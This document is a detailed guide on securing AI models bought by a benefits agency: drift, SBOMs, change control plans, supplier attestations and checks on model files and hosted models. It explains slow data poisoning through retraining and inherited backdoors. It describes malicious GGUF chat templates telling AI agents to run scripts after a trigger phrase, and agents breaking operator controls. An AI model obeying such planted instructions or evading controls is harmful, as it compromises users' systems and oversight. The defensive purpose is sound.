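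Falling back to an earlier version works when the current version is the problem, as with the poisoned version 2.0 in the earlier example. It does little against new fraud methods, because the earlier version learned from even older claims. The agency also needs the software, settings and cut-off that went with the old model, and that model may not be able to read the phone app's fields. A "known good" version may still have faults that nobody has found.

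Suspending the system stops the harm from bad scores but creates a backlog. If the agency receives 10,000 claims a month and staff need 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all by hand takes 2,500 hours a month, or about 17 full-time staff. Claimants may wait weeks for their rent money. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend more than they need to. If the agency knows that only app claims are affected, it can send those to staff and let the model keep scoring paper claims.

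Retraining is the main remedy for concept drift. It is slow because the supplier needs enough new verdicts to train on, and attackers can exploit the process.

### How retraining on live data can admit poison

NSA and its partners recommend regularly retraining models on the latest data to counter drift. Suppose the supplier does this every month and labels every uninvestigated claim as honest. A fraud ring submits claims that score about 0.75, just below the cut-off. The agency pays them without investigation, and the supplier adds them to the training set as honest. The next version might give similar claims 0.70, so the ring can make its next batch a little more blatant. The ring doesn't need to see the scores, because it learns from which claims the agency pays.

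Nobody has broken into anything, and the hashes and signatures are all valid. Because the scores change slowly, an agency that followed the rule of thumb would call this drift and retrain more often, which would speed up the poisoning. The same feedback loop can occur without a deliberate attack, because any fraud the model misses enters the training data labelled as honest.

For this reason, NSA and its partners want developers to verify and validate a model each time new data or user feedback goes into it, and to give the new data the same protection as the original training data. The European standard requires part of this. Developers, operators and data custodians "shall" repeat their checks and sanitisation when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. If the chatbot's supplier trains it on users' ratings, a group of users could teach it wrong answers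 by rating them as helpful.

ETSI also requires developers who offer outside access to a model through an API, a connection for other software, to guard against attacks through it. It gives rate limits as an example, partly because they make it harder to poison a model quickly. An attacker who poisons the model slowly can still stay within those limits.

The usual data checks would probably miss the ring's claims. A better defence is to stop treating uninvestigated claims as honest. The supplier could train only on claims with a verdict, provided these include the random sample as well as claims that already looked suspicious. It could also limit how many new training claims share an employer, address or bank account.

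Before release, the supplier should compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor. Suppose the original model catches 60% of fraud, and the supplier accepts any update that loses no more than one percentage point. After twelve monthly updates that each pass this test, the model could be catching only 48%.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

ETSI recommends that developers test a major update as though it were a new model, but it does not define "major". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles a similar problem for medical devices with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer submits a plan with the device, the FDA reviews the planned changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without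 applying again each time.

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan has three parts: a description of the changes; a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them; and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance also covers when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

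FDA's December 2024 edition, which has the same three parts, describes the protocol in detail. The manufacturer states what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or an observed drift. It keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model, sets the pass mark in advance, and compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If an update fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

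Among other questions, FDA suggests that manufacturers consider how they prevent malicious additions to or deletions from the data and whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen. FDA says the changes that may suit a plan include retraining on new data from the same patient population and the same type of signal. The manufacturer could therefore plan to retrain this software on new intensive care recordings, but it could not use the plan to offer the software for home use if that went beyond the device's intended use.

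FDA describes its guidance as nonbinding, but a plan it has authorised has legal force. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. No such regulator reviews updates to the fraud model, so the agency would have to put a plan into its contract. It might look like this, with invented figures:

| Allowed change | Trigger | Test before release |
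|---|---|---|
| Retrain on newly closed investigations | 2,000 new verdicts, or drift confirmed by a random sample | Catches at least as much fraud in held-back claims as the original and current versions, with no more false alarms in any region |
| Move the cut-off between 0.65 and 0.85 | Estimated fraud rate rises or falls by half | A sample of the claims affected supports the new cut-off, and staff can handle the caseload |
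| Accept a form field in a new format | Notice from the team that runs the form | Reference claims get the same scores in both formats |

Any other change, such as adding a new source of data about claimants, would need fresh approval. The agency should hold the test claims itself so that the supplier cannot train on them. It should also replace some of them every year, because a supplier that repeatedly sees results on the same claims can gradually fit its model to them. FDA raises this risk too.

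A plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. FDA advises manufacturers to include a limited number of specific changes, and it expects that most changes to the plan will need review. A new kind of fraud may require a response before that review is finished. A model that passes the agreed tests may also still contain a backdoor.

Plans are harder to apply to generative AI products that depend on another company's model. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper suggests that manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. The paper does not set policy, and was open for comments until 19 October.

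### Recovery plans and the October 2026 practices

ETSI's European standard requires operators ("shall") to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems. It also requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan. But it only recommends ("should") that operators ensure they can restore a known good state. An agency's recovery plan could therefore conform to the standard even if the agency has no earlier model to restore. To check that it can restore one, the agency can load the previous version on a test system once a year, score the reference claims and compare the results with the saved scores.

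On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling what they call "SI control incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence") while training and evaluating AI agents. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. The practices do not address drift as such. National Law Review points out that the definition also excludes actions that an attacker causes, for example through a backdoor. A poisoned fraud model therefore falls outside it. The practices are intended mainly for organisations that test highly capable agents before release, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

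Some of the recovery steps would suit the fraud model anyway. The agencies advise operators to rebuild from verified copies of the model and its software, and to confirm that monitors and logs work before restarting. They also suggest replaying the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it, which the benefits agency could do by running the frauds it missed through the repaired system.

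NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. If a fraud model drifted and wrongly stopped people's benefits, the incident would probably belong in the second part, which NIST has not yet committed to produce.

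## What suppliers are asked to disclose

Only the supplier has some of the facts the benefits agency needs to trace a poisoned dataset or work out which earlier version of a model is safe to restore. The G7 list of May 2026 gives the most detail of the main documents on which facts to ask for.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group brings together the seven countries' cyber agencies and works with the European Commission. It outlined the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and chose the elements between August 2025 and February 2026. The list is voluntary. But the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

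### The seven clusters

The list has 50 elements in seven groups, which the G7 agencies call clusters.

The ten metadata elements describe the SBOM itself, including who wrote it, when, and with which tool. The author does not have to be the company that made the model. A consultant who examines only a finished model file cannot see what data went into it, so the agency should check the "generation context" element, which records the stage at which the author produced the SBOM. The cluster also has elements for the author's signature and for recording that one component includes another or derives from it. Software can use these recorded relationships to trace a fine-tuned model back to its base.

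Nine elements describe the system as a whole, including its components, version and data flow. The agency can tell from the data flow whether claims leave its network, for example to be processed by another company's service. The element on data usage can link to a statement on whether the supplier uses customers' data to improve its model. If the supplier does, the agency should ask how it screens the new data.

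The models cluster is the largest, with 13 elements. The agency can use a model's hash to confirm that it received the listed file, the identifier to look the model up in vulnerability databases, and the licence to check that the supplier was allowed to adapt and sell it. The description covers the model's known limitations and its lineage, meaning the earlier models it was developed from.

Ten elements cover the datasets used for training, fine-tuning and evaluation, including each dataset's origin, hash, licence, sensitivity and statistics. The supplier's own manifest should already hold many of these. A buyer can use this information to look for a poisoned source and to check whether the test data derives from the training data.

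The two infrastructure elements are the software needed to run the system and a link to a list of the hardware. The agency would check these if researchers found a flaw in a library that loads model files. The four security elements cover protective measures, certifications, known vulnerabilities and the producer's security contact file. The agency can confirm a certificate with its issuer, but without test results it has only the producer's claim about a protective measure.

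The last cluster, performance indicators, has one element for security metrics, such as resistance to manipulation, and one for operational performance. The agency can compare the operational figures with the service levels in its contract.

### What the list leaves out

The example operational indicators are uptime, latency, time to resolve incidents, request volume and load balancing. None of them measures drift. A fraud detection model could have perfect uptime and still miss half of all fraud. The list is only illustrative, so a supplier could add a drift measure.

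The dataset statistics could partly fill this gap. Suppose the supplier reports that rents in the training data average £600 with a standard deviation of £100. If rents in live claims average £630, they have risen by 0.3 standard deviations. The agency cannot calculate a population stability index from these figures, however, because the index is calculated from the share of claims in each rent range. Very different distributions can also have the same average and standard deviation. The agency should therefore ask for the shares too, which would be most useful in the first months, before it has a reference period of its own.

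The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also lets an SBOM's author mark the version of a system or model as unknown if its producer gave none, and a model's hash as unknown if the author has no access to the file. If both the model's version and its hash are unknown, the agency cannot tell whether the SBOM describes the model it is running.

The G7 agencies considered adding an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how far it makes decisions by itself. They recognised that this would help buyers judge how much damage a compromised system could do. A poisoned fraud model that only recommends investigations does less harm than one that stops payments automatically. The agencies didn't make autonomy a separate element because countries may deal with it differently, for example through safety requirements. A buyer might partly infer a system's autonomy from the data flow, which can show that the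 system sends instructions to the payment software but not whether a person approves them first.

CycloneDX, a project that maintains one of the two main SBOM formats, plans to let suppliers record what an AI agent may do, which tools it may use, where it needs human approval and what it has actually done. These additions would come in version 2.0, announced for autumn 2026.

### The July 2026 elements for all software

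An SBOM for AI should contain the G7 elements in addition to those expected of any SBOM. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued in July with 17 partner agencies, replaced a US list from 2021. The new list has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself and also appear in the G7 metadata cluster. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm.

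The July document from CISA and its partners adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 list. It also allows a software bill of materials (SBOM) to omit files that are not code. A supplier could arguably leave out the model's weights and training data and still follow the document. An agency that asks only for "an SBOM" may therefore learn nothing about either.

The July document is more useful for its rules on keeping an SBOM up to date. Every new software version should have its own SBOM, so a supplier that retrains the fraud model monthly would issue twelve a year. SBOM authors should correct errors promptly. If a required field has no value, they should state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it. The G7 list provides only for "unknown", which a supplier could also use for information it is withholding. The agency should therefore extend the July rule on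 missing values to all 50 elements.

CISA wants one organisation named as the producer of each component, while the G7 agencies allow several producers for a model, such as the company that trained it and the one that fine-tuned it. A supplier can satisfy both by listing the base model and the fine-tuned model as separate components.

The scheme suits hosted services less well. If the agency's chatbot runs on a supplier's servers and changes several times a week, issuing a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both the supplier and the agency. CISA and its partners suggest providing SBOM snapshots through an API, but have not settled how often.

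### CycloneDX and SPDX

Software can search an SBOM only if the SBOM follows a format the software can read. The two widely used formats are CycloneDX and SPDX.

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) treats models and datasets as components, as it does software, and allows a model card to be attached to a model. The inventory's author can mark each part of it as complete, incomplete or unknown. A separate part of the format describes how a component was made, including how a model was trained.

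The Linux Foundation's SPDX standard added fields for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. To encourage adoption, the group made only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields compulsory. It left fields for a system's configuration and deployment until version 3.1. Version 3.0 also has no explicit way to record who took part in testing a system, which a buyer would want to know when judging the results.

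According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, organisations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a paper about generating such records during training, warns that competing and sometimes incompatible formats can confuse developers. CISA advises buyers to accept any widely used format that works with others. The buying agency should follow this advice, but it should also try loading a sample into its own tools before signing the contract.

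Neither format can ensure that a supplier's disclosures are true. Ecma International states that its standard defines no mechanism for verifying that an SBOM is accurate or complete.

### An entry for a fine-tuned model

Suppose that after the university's break-in, the supplier releases version 2.1 of the fraud model. It makes this version by fine-tuning a public model called Plover on the agency's own claims. The main parts of the entry might look like this, with invented details and shortened hashes:

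| Element | Value |
|---|---|
| Name, version and date | Fraud scorer 2.1, 14 September 2026 |
| Producer | The supplier |
| Hash of the model file | c05f7e (SHA-256) |
| Derived from | Plover 1.3, made by a research institute; hash 91ab3d |
| Base model's training data | Insurance claims dataset, release 4, hash 3fd620; other data unknown |
| Fine-tuning data | Benefits agency's closed claims, received 3 February 2026; hash 7c41e9; labelled with investigators' verdicts |
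| Licence | Supplier's commercial licence; Apache 2.0 for Plover |
| Known weaknesses | Misses more fraud in rural claims; untested on self-employed claimants |

Plover would go under "ancestors", the property that CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* provides for the component from which a model derives. SPDX has the fields "limitation" and "knownBias" for weaknesses, and "dataCollectionProcess" for how the data was gathered.

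In November, the institute announces that an attacker replaced the Plover 1.3 file on a download site for two days, and publishes the false file's hash, b8e417. The agency searches the SBOMs of all its systems for Plover and finds it listed in the fraud scorer's. The hash listed there is 91ab3d, so the supplier did not start from the false file. If 91ab3d also matches the institute's hash for the genuine file, this attack did not affect the agency. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and therefore its hash, so the agency needed a hash of Plover recorded before fine-tuning began and could not have checked by hashing the fraud scorer.

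Suppose instead that researchers find poisoned records in release 4 of the insurance dataset. The agency never used that dataset, but the search shows that Plover's developers did, so the fraud scorer may have inherited a backdoor. The agency can send high-risk claims to staff while it asks the supplier whether any backdoor survived fine-tuning.

The supplier might reply with a VEX statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a known flaw affects a product. These statements save work when a vulnerable component cannot do harm in a particular product. But according to CycloneDX, they currently tend to rely on the supplier's word, so the agency should also ask for test results.

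If the entry does not mention the poisoned dataset, the agency cannot tell whether it is affected. CISA says the recipient of an SBOM should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect it if the SBOM does not list the vulnerable component, but this works only if the list is complete. Because the entry includes the words "other data unknown", the agency knows it still has to ask the institute. Without them, it could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

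ANSSI, France's cyber agency, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that an SBOM reduces the time needed to respond to vulnerabilities and breaches. An agency with forty AI systems can search once instead of writing to forty suppliers. But somebody still has to learn of the compromise, run the search and act on the result. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an SBOM for AI is not enough to improve security along the supply chain. Buyers also need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

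### Model cards, test findings and unresolved threats

An SBOM is mainly for software to search, while a model card is for people to read. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) says that model cards mostly document a model's behaviour and intended use. For example, the fraud model's card might state that staff should not stop a payment because of a score alone. The same facts can often go into both documents. In a trial at a multinational software company described by Rajbahadur and colleagues, the SPDX fields could supply 60% of the fields in the company's existing model cards.

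ETSI recommends that developers share documentation with operators covering the sources of training data, such as fine-tuning data and user feedback, and the system's limitations, guardrails and likely failure modes. It also recommends sharing test findings. These are all "should" provisions.

However, a developer that identifies a security threat it cannot resolve "shall" tell the system operator, who "shall" tell the users. A supplier that suspects a backdoor in Plover and cannot remove it would have to warn the agency. The standard only recommends that the warning describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it, so a supplier could conform with a single vague sentence.

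Another provision requires operators to give users guidance on the model's limitations and potential failure modes, and an outside developer "shall" provide all the information needed to help them do so. The agency could use this to insist on being told about the rural claims, but it would be harder to argue that staff need a list of training data to use the model properly.

ETSI also places requirements on the buyer. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model has to be able to justify the decision in writing, assess the risks, put controls in place and share the justification with users. The lack of an alternative supplier is an acceptable reason.

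NCSC-NZ and its partners advise organisations to require a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI or equivalent documentation, and to choose models that list their data sources and known limitations. For each risk, they suggest a question for suppliers, such as how the supplier ensures that nobody has tampered with its training data. A supplier can answer that with "we follow industry best practice", so the results of a test with planted records would be more informative.

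A test result is also more useful when the buyer can examine the evidence behind it. If the supplier says only that its model catches 60% of fraud, the agency can't check that figure. Useful evidence would include the hash of the tested model, a description of the test claims, the number of frauds among them, the results and the name of the tester. With 50 frauds in the test, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 50%. With 5,000 frauds, the margin is about 1.4 points. ETSI recommends independent testers for security testing, which makes it harder for a supplier to report only its best results, although even good evidence covers only what was tested.

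### Certifying that data contains nothing "known" to be compromised

In their data security sheet, NSA and its partners (2025) say developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt) should be able to provide an attestation, or formal statement, that their training data contained no "known compromised data". They advise buyers to strongly consider requiring one before using another party's data or models.

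The agencies do not explain who has to know of the compromise, or how thoroughly the supplier has to check for it. If the supplier had signed a certificate for version 2.0 of the fraud model in June, two months before the university announced its break-in, the certificate would have been true even though the training data contained the intruder's false claims.

The wording can also reward suppliers for not checking their data. A supplier that doesn't check won't know of any problems and can sign immediately, whereas one that finds a suspicious batch must deal with it before signing.

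NSA and its partners ask more of curators, who assemble datasets for others to use. They say curators should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. This is a much stronger claim because it isn't limited to known problems. No curator of billions of web pages could honestly make it without the qualifier "to the best of their ability", so the buyer still has to find out how much ability and effort were involved.

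A certificate is still worth having because it gives the agency a clear claim against a supplier that knew about the break-in and signed anyway, provided the agency can prove what the supplier knew. The audit rights that NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest putting in contracts would help the agency prove it. The threat of a claim also gives somebody at the supplier a reason to ask questions before signing.

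The agency can ask for a more useful statement. In it, the supplier should identify the training files by hash, list the reports of compromised data it compared them with and when, and describe its other checks and their results. The supplier should also specify whether the statement covers the base model's data, and promise to notify the agency within, say, five working days if it later learns of a problem.

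CycloneDX can record such statements. A supplier can attach evidence to each claim and sign the result, and others can add counter-claims with their own evidence. Version 2.0 is meant to show a supplier's conclusion and an independent auditor's side by side. But *AIBoMGen* reports that commercial training platforms such as Google Colab and AWS SageMaker have no built-in support for tracking provenance and produce no cryptographic evidence during training. Many suppliers would therefore have to create their own records to use as evidence.

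### Why suppliers object, and what buyers can reply

A supplier's most valuable trade secret may be how it selected, cleaned and labelled its data, especially if competitors can download the same base model. ETSI requires developers to protect confidential training data and weights, and recommends checking that nobody, including the model's operators, can reconstruct them from its answers.

Secrecy is a weak reason for withholding most of an SBOM, however. A competitor would learn very little from a model's name, version, hash and licence. The supplier also cannot justify keeping the agency's own claims secret from the agency. Secrecy is a stronger reason for withholding labelling methods, training settings and data bought under confidential contracts.

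Suppliers can disclose those in tiers. Ecma International describes recording how a component was made in a separate document, linked to the SBOM but with its own access controls. The fraud model's supplier might publish the name, version and licence, give the agency's security team the components, data sources and weaknesses, and show its training methods only to an independent assessor. CISA accepts access controls if they do not stop authorised recipients from loading the SBOM into their trusted security tools, so an SBOM that the agency may read only in the supplier's office would not be acceptable. CISA also wants SBOM authors to have a process for handling questions about redacted security information, and says buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if it withholds essential data.

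A supplier could also keep its list of datasets secret and answer questions about it. The agency would send the hash of a poisoned file, and the supplier would say whether it had trained on that file. CycloneDX plans a similar API that would let buyers ask for single facts, such as whether a vulnerability affects a product. Answering questions this way reveals little to competitors, but the agency has to trust each answer and would get none if the supplier went out of business. If a third party held a copy of the list, the agency could still get answers after the supplier closed.

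Disclosure can also help attackers. If the supplier names the web dataset it will use for next month's retraining, an attacker can look for expired domains in it. Naming a dataset it has already used carries less risk, because nobody can now poison the copy that trained the model. A public list of weaknesses is more dangerous, since fraudsters who read it would know to submit rural claims, so the agency should get that list in confidence.

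Complete confidentiality conflicts with ETSI's rule that operators tell users about unresolved threats. Staff use the fraud model, but any claimant with a phone can use the chatbot. The agency would have to warn chatbot users that they may get wrong answers, but without explaining how to cause them.

A more practical objection is that disclosure takes work. Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. One, an engineer at a start-up that usually gave documentation a low priority, then spent a lot of time explaining things nobody had written down. In the trial at the multinational, software could fill in 40% of the fields for other companies' models by collecting information from the web and services such as Hugging Face, a large model repository. People would have to supply the rest or mark it unknown.

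CISA and its partners say SBOM tools for software in general have improved greatly since 2021. For AI, *AIBoMGen* still found that a lack of mature, easy-to-use tools was holding back adoption. The work is also a greater burden for a small supplier than for a large one. For a simple fraud model, the agency could start with the eight rows in the table above. After a monthly retraining, the supplier would usually need to change only the version, date, hash and fine-tuning data, and check that the listed weaknesses still apply.

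A supplier cannot list data that it did not collect and that the base model's developer never disclosed. It can honestly write "unknown", and CISA points out that the buyer learns something from this about both the software and the SBOM's author. The agency can then prefer a better documented model or add controls. To discourage suppliers from writing "unknown" without checking, the contract could require the supplier to show that it asked the developer. If every suitable base model has the same gap, the agency still has little leverage over the developer, which has no contract with the agency and may not need the supplier's business.

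## Checking a supplier's model on receipt and after every change

An SBOM helps the benefits agency only if it describes the model the agency uses. The fraud model arrives as a file, so the agency can compare it with the SBOM and keep it unchanged for as long as it likes. The chatbot runs on a supplier's servers, where the supplier can change the model at any time and the agency sees only the chatbot's answers.

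### Checks on a model file

The agency should download the fraud model from the address in its contract and check the signature before anyone opens the file. It should get the supplier's public key by a separate route, ideally when it signs the contract, because an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a key published beside it. It should then compare the hash of every file in the package, including scripts and settings, with the supplier's list. A match shows only that the supplier released these files.

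The file format determines whether loading a model can run a program. Weights are numbers, but some formats, such as Python's pickle, also store instructions for rebuilding the model. The computer carries out those instructions when somebody loads the file, and an attacker can add malicious ones. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend formats that hold only weights or a fixed description of the calculation, and loading options that accept nothing else. They say these rarely have significant downsides, so the agency can reasonably require such a format in its contract.

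A malware scan is quick, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is safe. In early 2025, models on the Hugging Face repository gave attackers remote access to computers, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. NCSC-NZ cites research from the same year that found malicious model files repeatedly appearing on popular platforms without triggering their security checks.

The agency should first load the model on an isolated machine that holds no real claims and logs every attempt to connect to the internet. A fraud scorer has no reason to connect. On the same machine, the agency can score a set of claims for which the supplier has provided the expected scores. ETSI requires operators to test a system before deployment "with support from Developers", which gives the agency grounds to ask for those scores. Any difference beyond rounding means that the file or its settings are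 wrong, but neither test would detect a dormant backdoor.

NCSC-NZ also suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt malware hidden in its weights. This often makes the model perform worse. It also changes the file's hash, so the agency using the model would have to keep the original file and test the altered one as a new version.

Versions that pass go into a register of approved models. The agency's might look like this, with invented details:

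| Model | Identifier | Tests passed (2026) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scorer 1.1 | Hash 8d20b4 | 9 March | Approved as fallback |
| Fraud scorer 2.0 | Hash 47e9c1 | 27 May | Withdrawn in August, poisoned data |
| Fraud scorer 2.1 | Hash c05f7e | 25 September | In use |
| Chatbot | Supplier's version name, no hash | 30 June | In use |

The register protects the agency only if its systems block any model that isn't in it. *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, recommends checking a model's hash every time a system loads it. An auditor can test this check by changing one byte in a copy of version 2.1 and trying to start the system with the altered copy.

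### Two incidents on Hugging Face

In May 2026 an impostor published what looked like a privacy tool from OpenAI on Hugging Face. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, the impostor copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a script that downloaded a password-stealing program. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says those numbers are almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated.

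Checking the publisher's account or comparing every file with OpenAI's own release would have exposed the fraud. A safe format for the weights would not have helped, because the malware came through the script. An isolated test could easily have missed the malware, because the attack worked only on Windows and the password stealer checked for signs that it was running on a virtual machine, which test software often uses. A log of network connections should still have shown the script contacting an unrelated website.

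The second incident shows why buyers should repeat the checks after every change. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The title refers to victims, but Hugging Face counts downloads, so fewer people may have been affected.

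All five models used GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. In two of them, the attacker had hidden a remote-control program after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software never reads. The program could not start by itself. On the day of the scan, the attacker rewrote both models' chat templates, the short programs that prepare each conversation for the model. From then on, the models' replies would include a request to run a command that started the hidden program.

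GGUF stores the template and the weights in one file, so the rewrite changed the file's hash. An organisation that had approved the earlier file and loaded only files matching its hash would have been left with a dormant program. A scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have found nothing, because the attacker had put half a megabyte of filler after one copy of the program and compressed the other.

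The remaining three models had templates containing instructions for AI agents to download and run a script, but only after a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests would probably have missed these instructions, but anyone who read the template could have seen them. Safetensors, another common format, blocks the first trick because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end. Safetensors models still come with chat templates in a separate file, so the agency would have to read those too.

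By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but one of the files was still available on another platform. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) identified it by its hash without downloading it. Five in 3.27 million is a low rate, about one in 650,000, but it covers only malicious GGUF files, not poisoned weights.

### Why a buyer cannot hash a hosted model

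The chatbot's supplier could send the agency the correct hash of one model and run another. The agency never holds the model file, so it cannot compute the hash itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) discusses cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a particular model. One method takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a faster one still needs the supplier's cooperation.

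The agency therefore has to rely on a fixed version, which the supplier promises not to change, and on advance notice, preview access and its own tests. Four provisions of the European standard deal with these:

| Provision | Who | What it says | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and operators | "Shall" re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Which evaluations, and what result is good enough |
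| 5.2.3-4 | Operators | "Shall" tell users, in an accessible way, before updating a model | How long before |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | "Should" treat a major update as a new version and repeat security testing and evaluation | What counts as major |
| 5.4.1-3 | Developers | "Should" help operators evaluate and respond to changes, for example through preview access and versioned APIs | Whether the operator gets any help at all |

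The two requirements that bind the agency depend on information only the supplier has. The agency must warn claimants before the chatbot's model changes, but the standard doesn't require the supplier to warn the agency first. It requires developers to notify operators of security updates, but sets no deadline and doesn't mention other changes. The agency needs a notice clause in its contract to be sure it can warn claimants in time.

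### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence that hosted models change. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. Some news reports took the paper's first version to mean that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

One of the study's tests asked whether a number was prime, and in the first edition every number was. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University repeated the test with 500 numbers that were not prime in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence that it had become less capable.

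Chen and colleagues' revised edition used 500 primes and 500 composites (numbers that are not prime). GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version called almost 99% of the numbers composite. The March version did better here than in the Princeton test, probably because Chen and colleagues picked composites at random, so many were even and easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out any number with a factor below 30.

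The programming test shows the difference between behaviour and ability more clearly. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. A company that fed the answers straight into other software would have found its product broken even though the model had improved. The agency should therefore test the chatbot with the same instructions and surrounding software that claimants use.

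Averages can also hide changes. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. An update can improve security while breaking something else. A well-known trick for getting around safety rules worked on 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. An agency that stayed on the March version to keep its software working would have missed that improvement.

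In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general. The study also compared versions that OpenAI had openly released as different, so it cannot show whether a version that is supposed to stay the same does.

### Unannounced changes

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests for a hosted model) for changes. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely first tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because the servers process requests in batches and spread them over different machines. The researchers therefore compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only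 large jumps.

They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three were to models with publicly available weights, which a customer might expect to be the most stable. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two did not answer. The method cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware or software, so some of the 37 may have made no difference to users.

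Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints the researchers could reach through one large gateway reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected changes from the models' answers alone. They looked for short prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first words, because even a tiny change to the model makes it favour one of them. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight changed and stayed changed. Hourly checks would have cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, so the agency could easily afford them and run its full tests when a check detects a change.

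A supplier cannot give notice of a change it does not know about. According to the same paper, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak. The usual service reports would not have helped customers notice such a fault. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that uptime and speed can look normal while the model behind an endpoint changes.

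### A regression test on 500 cases

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Suppose the chatbot's supplier offers a preview of its next version, and the agency tests both versions on 500 fixed questions with agreed answers. The current version gets 460 right and the new one 445, a fall from 92% to 89%.

Both versions answered the same questions, so the agency should compare them question by question:

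| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Current version right** | 430 | 30 |
| **Current version wrong** | 15 | 25 |

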